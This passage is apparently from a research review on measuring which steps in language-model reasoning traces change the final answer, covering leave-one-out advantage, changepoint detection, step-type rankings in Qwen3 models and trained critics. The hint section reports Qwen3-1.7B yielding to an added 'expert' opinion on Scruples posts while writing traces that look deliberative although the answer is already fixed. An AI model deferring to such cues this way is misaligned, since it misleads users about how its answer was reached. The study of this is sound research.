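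Du and colleagues call the part in square brackets leave-one-out advantage. Like counterfactual importance, it compares the original step only with different ones. In the invented example, 60 of the 100 new sentences meant the same as the original, so π is 0.6. The rollouts with a different sentence were right 40% of the time, so the bracket is 0.90 − 0.40 = 0.50. Multiplying this by 1 − π, which is 0.4, gives the same advantage of 0.20 as before.

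If the model wrote the same sentence 95 times in 100, the bracket could still be 0.50, but the advantage would be only 0.025. The sentence's counterfactual importance would be unchanged. Du and colleagues illustrate this with a logic problem that a strong model always solves. A step that works out part of the expression may be necessary, in that a different result there would have led to a wrong answer, but its advantage is zero. They regard this as correct because the step tells us nothing new about what the model will answer. *The Potential of CoT for Reasoning* (2026), which uses the same quantity as V under the name "potential", concludes that such a step can't necessarily be skipped. A long multiplication may add nothing to the odds because the model does it reliably, but the model still has to do it.

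Leave-one-out advantage magnifies any measurement error when π is close to 1, because it is divided by 1 − π. Du and colleagues see the same problem in counterfactual importance when few replacements differ in meaning. They proved how the two kinds of advantage are related but didn't measure the leave-one-out version, because it is hard to decide when two steps really differ.

### Which steps count as consequential

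Du and colleagues call a step consequential if it changes the odds of the target answer by more than 10 percentage points in either direction. They ran 50 rollouts from each position, too few to test this by comparing neighbouring positions. With 50 rollouts, that comparison reliably detects only differences of about 28 percentage points or more, and detecting a difference of 10 would take nearly 400 rollouts per position. With the 100 rollouts that Bogdan and colleagues used, the smallest reliably detectable difference would be about 20 percentage points.

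They therefore pooled the rollouts from many points, on the assumption that the odds stay level for a while and then jump:

1. Estimate the odds of the target answer at every step of the trace.
2. Divide the trace into stretches with constant odds, using an algorithm for detecting changepoints. The algorithm pays a penalty for each extra stretch, set so that it splits a flat series at most 2% of the time.
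3. Keep a changepoint only if the probability that the jump exceeds 10 points is at least 95%.
4. Keep it only if the data tie the jump to a single step.

The algorithm found 17,310 changepoints. Of these, 10,061 were large enough, and 7,563 could also be tied to one step. The median jump among them was 31 points. When Du and colleagues selected steps with half of the rollouts and checked them with the other half, 97% to 99% of the selected steps passed again, compared with only 10% to 36% of steps selected by comparing neighbouring points. These results are good reason to trust the labels and to be cautious about importance scores for single sentences that rest on two neighbouring points.

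In simulations, the method found a jump of 15 points only about half the time. It also tends to credit a slow climb to one step within it. Du and colleagues found signs of such climbs in 4% to 13% of traces, most often with the model's thinking mode on. A plan that raises the odds of the answer gradually as the model carries it out could therefore lose credit.

### The ranking in Qwen3 models

Qwen3 models have an optional thinking mode, in which they write a long reasoning trace before answering. Without it, they write shorter working. Du and colleagues turned thinking mode off and tested the models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters on 30 problems from each of six mathematics sets: AIME 2024, 2025 and 2026, AMC 2023, MATH500 and GSM8K. Each model wrote 10 responses per problem, or 1,800 in all. Unlike Bogdan and colleagues, Du and colleagues did not select problems with mixed results.

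The tests with thinking mode on covered only the smallest model and only AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and GSM8K. Responses longer than 600 steps were dropped, which left 731 of 900. A step is a passage between blank lines. GPT-5.4 mini assigned each step a type, using the types of Bogdan and colleagues plus one for formatting marks.

They report what share of each type's steps are consequential. The table lists the types with the highest shares in traces that ended in a correct answer.

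| Thinking mode | Problems | Types most often consequential |
|---|---|---|
| Off | All six sets | Uncertainty management and self-checking |
| On | AIME 2024 | Uncertainty management |
| On | AIME 2025 | Uncertainty management, then stating the final answer |
| On | GSM8K | Active computation |
| On | Average of the three sets | Active computation and uncertainty management |

Without thinking mode, the leading step types were similar across all three model sizes, except on GSM8K. In traces that ended in a wrong answer, stating the final answer was most often the consequential step type, with thinking mode on or off. Du and colleagues suggest that without thinking mode, the model often produces a wrong answer at the very end that its earlier steps did not lead to.

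The result supports the 2025 finding about doubt. Uncertainty management is among the leading types in every average, and it comes first on the AIME problems, which most closely match the hard problems in the earlier experiment. Du and colleagues never name planning among the leading types, with or without thinking mode, so their experiment does not support the claim about plans. The result for calculations contradicts the earlier ranking, at least for thinking mode, because Bogdan and colleagues found that active computation was the most common type but had relatively low importance.

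Some of the contradiction comes from GSM8K. The 1.7-billion-parameter model usually solves GSM8K problems without any consequential step, so the first-place ranking of calculations in correct GSM8K traces probably rests on few cases. The whole thinking-mode experiment yielded only 617 consequential steps, an average of about 11 for each combination of the nine step types, three problem sets and two outcomes, so small differences in rank mean little.

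#### Why plans might have dropped out of the lead

The two experiments could rank step types differently because Bogdan and colleagues averaged the scores, while Du and colleagues counted the steps that passed a threshold. Suppose that 2 of 100 plans have a KL divergence of 2.0, 5 of 100 calculations have a divergence of 0.3, and all the other steps have zero. Plans then have the higher average, 0.04 to 0.015, but more calculations pass a threshold below 0.3, 5 to 2. The base-16 trace suggests that a few plans do have large effects while most have little, since one plan there decided the answer and three others only announced the next step.

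Splitting the reasoning into steps at blank lines could also understate the effect of plans. One step can contain both a plan and the calculation that carries it out, and if the labeling model classifies that step as active computation, the plan's effect counts toward that category.

Advantage includes the rollouts in which the model repeats the original step, and models repeat calculations more often than plans. This should lower the score of calculations in the Qwen3 experiment, yet they did better there. But the filter for meaning that Bogdan and colleagues used may wrongly treat two calculations with different results as the same sentence, since they differ by only a digit. Advantage keeps those rollouts, so it can count arithmetic slips that the filter discards. A small model probably also makes more such slips. Running both measures on the same traces would show how much the measure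 and the model each contribute.

The labels are another source of error. Jeong, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Beneath the Surface of Chains-of-Thought*, checked GPT-5's labels against those of human readers, who assigned passages of mathematical reasoning to one of eight operations such as recall, deduction and arithmetic. GPT-5 agreed with the human majority on 64 of 84 passages, or 76%, and the three people who read each passage didn't always agree with one another. The eight operations don't include doubt, so the 76% figure doesn't carry over directly to uncertainty management, but it suggests that a sizeable minority of labels in this kind of work are open to dispute.

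Jeong and colleagues also found that a passage's position in the trace predicted its operation fairly well, though less well than its words did. On traces by Qwen3-8B, a classifier given only the position scored 0.72 and one given the words scored 0.85, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. This somewhat supports the earlier concern that a ranking by type is partly a ranking by position.

### Most steps change nothing

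Consequential steps are rare, making up 1.8% of steps for the 1.7-billion-parameter model without thinking mode and about 0.5% with it, or less than one per trace on average. A step's type changes the odds that it matters, but a type can lead the ranking even though the great majority of its steps have no measurable effect.

Consequential steps are more common on harder problems. With thinking mode off, nearly all responses to AIME problems contained at least one, while many responses to GSM8K and MATH500 problems had none. Du and colleagues expected this, since a step can't change the odds much if the model will reach the same answer whatever it writes.

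They also sorted traces by how the odds changed from the first step to the last. They call the odds high at a point if the model reaches the target answer from there in more than half of rollouts, by a wide enough margin to rule out chance. With 50 rollouts, that means at least 32 successes.

| Share of traces | Thinking mode off | Thinking mode on |
|---|---|---|
| All traces: odds of the correct answer high throughout | 24% (1.7B) | 61% |
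| Wrong traces: odds of that wrong answer high throughout | 1–3% | 12.4% |
| Wrong traces: odds climbed gradually | 39–46% | 59% |
| Wrong traces: odds climbed suddenly, mostly in one step | 48–56% | 24% |

With thinking mode, 61% of traces were likely to succeed from the first step onwards, compared with 24% without it. Larger models without thinking mode also had more such traces, 39% for the 8-billion-parameter model against 25% for the smallest. Du and colleagues conclude that both improvements come from problems that are "effectively solved before the response begins", rather than from more traces recovering midway.

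The 61% is probably too high, because the experimenters dropped the longest 19% of thinking traces, and long traces tend to come from hard problems. But even if none of the dropped traces had been likely to succeed throughout, the share would still be about 49%, twice the figure without thinking mode.

"Solved" is too strong a word for what they measured. The odds at the first step are those of a model that goes on to write its full trace, so they don't show that it could answer without the trace. They also include the effect of any later self-correction. Suppose the model makes a mistake in half of its rollouts and always notices it a few sentences later. Its odds are then high from the first step, and no single doubt raises them, because the model would write another doubt if it didn't write that one. The doubts would still be essential as a group. This could be why forbidding doubt words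 lowered several models' accuracy on hard problems, although single doubts rarely decide an answer.

In most traces that reached a wrong answer in thinking mode, the odds of that answer rose gradually, so no single step was responsible. This also limits the ranking by type, because a method that detects jumps will leave much of the process unexplained.

*Answer-Distribution Trajectories* (2026) divides correct traces in a similar way, by whether the right answer is dominant among the answers the model might give. In a stable success it is dominant throughout, in a rescue it becomes dominant only later, and in a detour it stops being dominant for a time and then becomes dominant again. In a fourth group, fragile successes, the model gives the right answer without it being dominant at the end. A study of only correct traces would count these lucky cases as successful reasoning. In some failed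 traces, the right answer was dominant at one point, but the model's later reasoning led it to a wrong one. A doubt could plausibly cause either a rescue or such a failure, so a step type with many consequential steps doesn't necessarily improve answers.

### A hint that leaves nothing to decide

Du and colleagues also used advantage to examine how a hint affects a trace. They used Scruples, a collection of real anecdotes from an online forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, and chose the 100 posts with the most votes that the author was in the wrong. Qwen3-1.7B, in thinking mode, judged each post twice, once as written and once with an added remark that an expert did not think the author was at fault.

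The model sided with the author in 37 cases without the hint and 95 with it. The share of traces with at least one consequential step dropped from 58% to 15%, and the share of steps that were consequential dropped from 5.0% to 1.4%. In one example, the odds of the final answer were close to 100% throughout, so even the sentences that discussed the expert's opinion barely changed them. The hint had the same effect on the 37 posts where the model would have agreed with the expert anyway. The model went against the hint in only five traces, which is too few to draw conclusions about them.

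A trace written after such a hint may contain plans, doubts and reconsiderations that look just like those in any other trace, so their presence doesn't show that the answer was still undecided. For example, the model weighs the intentions of the person in the post, asks whether he went too far, and writes "Alternatively".

This seems to conflict with the strong anchors that Duszenko found in most traces where a model gave in to a user. In his examples, though, the model still favoured the right answer when it began to write, and the anchors clustered between 5% and 15% of the way through. In the Scruples test, the hint had usually decided the answer before the model wrote anything. Macar and colleagues studied hints that changed the answer on only some attempts, and found that their influence built up gradually over the trace. The three results are consistent if a strong hint decides the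 answer at once, so that no sentence affects it, while a weaker hint leaves the answer to be decided during the trace.

### Whether a reader can pick out the steps that matter

A step's type is labeled from its text, so the label can't indicate the step's importance any better than the text does. Du and colleagues tested how well the text indicates a step's importance. In the geometry trace described at the start, any scheme of types would group the two nearly identical doubts together, but only the later one changed the odds of the answer.

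Du and colleagues gave language models the problem, the target answer, the complete trace and one step, and asked them to rate the step's advantage. They scored the ratings from 0 to 1, with higher scores for ranking the truly consequential steps above the others. Guessing would score about 0.02. Even a perfect judge would score below 1 because the labels contain sampling error, so the researchers checked one half of the rollouts against the other and estimated a ceiling of about 0.6. The best of the four judges, Qwen3.6-27B, scored 0.065. When the judges instead estimated the odds of the answer before and after the step, and the researchers took the difference, the results were no better than guessing.

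Training helped, but mostly on traces that ended in a wrong answer. Du and colleagues made critics by fine-tuning the same four models on steps with known values. Among the 0.5% of steps that the stronger critics rated most important in wrong traces, 55% to 60% were consequential, about the most that sampling error allows. In correct traces the figure was 8% to 16%, against a ceiling of 72%. The larger critics did little better than the small ones.

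The gap between correct and wrong traces may be smaller than it looks. Wrong traces often have a consequential step that states the final answer, and a critic can easily learn to spot those. When the target was the correct answer instead of the trace's own answer, the critics did at least as well on correct traces as on wrong ones, relative to guessing. The critics' difficulty with correct traces is the more serious result for anyone looking for the sentence where a model discovered its solution, because those sentences are in correct traces.

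Something in the text may still mark the important steps, despite these results. Earlier probe experiments found that a model's activations carry information about which steps an answer needs, even when the activations come from a second model that has only read the text. The critics might also improve with more training data. But if a large model that reads the entire trace can find only a fraction of the consequential steps, labeling steps as "plan" or "doubt" will identify fewer.

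### Other tests on mathematics in 2026

Several other works from 2026 repeat parts of the 2025 analysis or use similar methods on mathematics, but they don't reproduce its ranking by resampling. The attention-based result in *Hiding in Plain Sight* still comes closest to confirming the claim about plans, but it has no clear baseline. Plans and doubts made up almost 30% of all sentences in the 2025 traces, so any selection would likely include many of them.

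The weak result for blocked attention in *ReasoningFlow* held for QwQ-32B on AIME, for a second model with 32 billion parameters, and for the GPQA science questions. To rule out errors in their map of the steps, the researchers examined by hand 30 of the highest-scoring links that were missing from it. They concluded that the mismatch between the map and the scores was real.

*When Does In-Context Search Help?* (2026) tracked the odds of a correct answer in traces by R1-Distill-Qwen-7B on AIME 2025. The experimenters cut each trace about every 1,000 tokens, and separately at phrases such as "Wait", then had the model answer 100 times from each cut, with a limit of 1,024 tokens per answer. In successful traces the odds mostly rose, with occasional reversals, while in unsuccessful ones they stayed low and fluctuated. The change from one "Wait" to the next covers everything the model wrote in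 between, so a rise after a doubt could come from the doubt or from the calculation that followed. *Oops, Wait* also can't attribute a change to one sentence, because it finds the largest jump by comparing the average probability of the answer over the four steps before a point with the average over the four steps after it.

*Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens* (2026) isolates the effect of doubt better. After each step, the models rate their confidence and whether they are on track. The experimenters took problems that a model solved in some attempts and failed in others, cut the working after a chosen step, and changed only the two ratings. They set both to 95%, 50% or 10%, or left them as the model had written them. Another version added an instruction to re-examine the earlier steps if the on-track rating was below 50%. They sampled 27,568 continuations across four models.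 Because the reasoning before the ratings is identical in every version, any difference in the outcomes must come from the stated level of doubt or the added instruction.

The experimenters found that the models' own ratings rarely reflected an error, and that models change course in response to injected uncertainty but fail to monitor themselves. A doubt can therefore affect what a model does next even if the model seldom raises one at the right moment. However, the ratings are numbers in a fixed format, and the experimenters chose them. A model's own "Wait" refers to something specific in its working, and Macar and colleagues found that such doubts had much larger effects than inserted ones.
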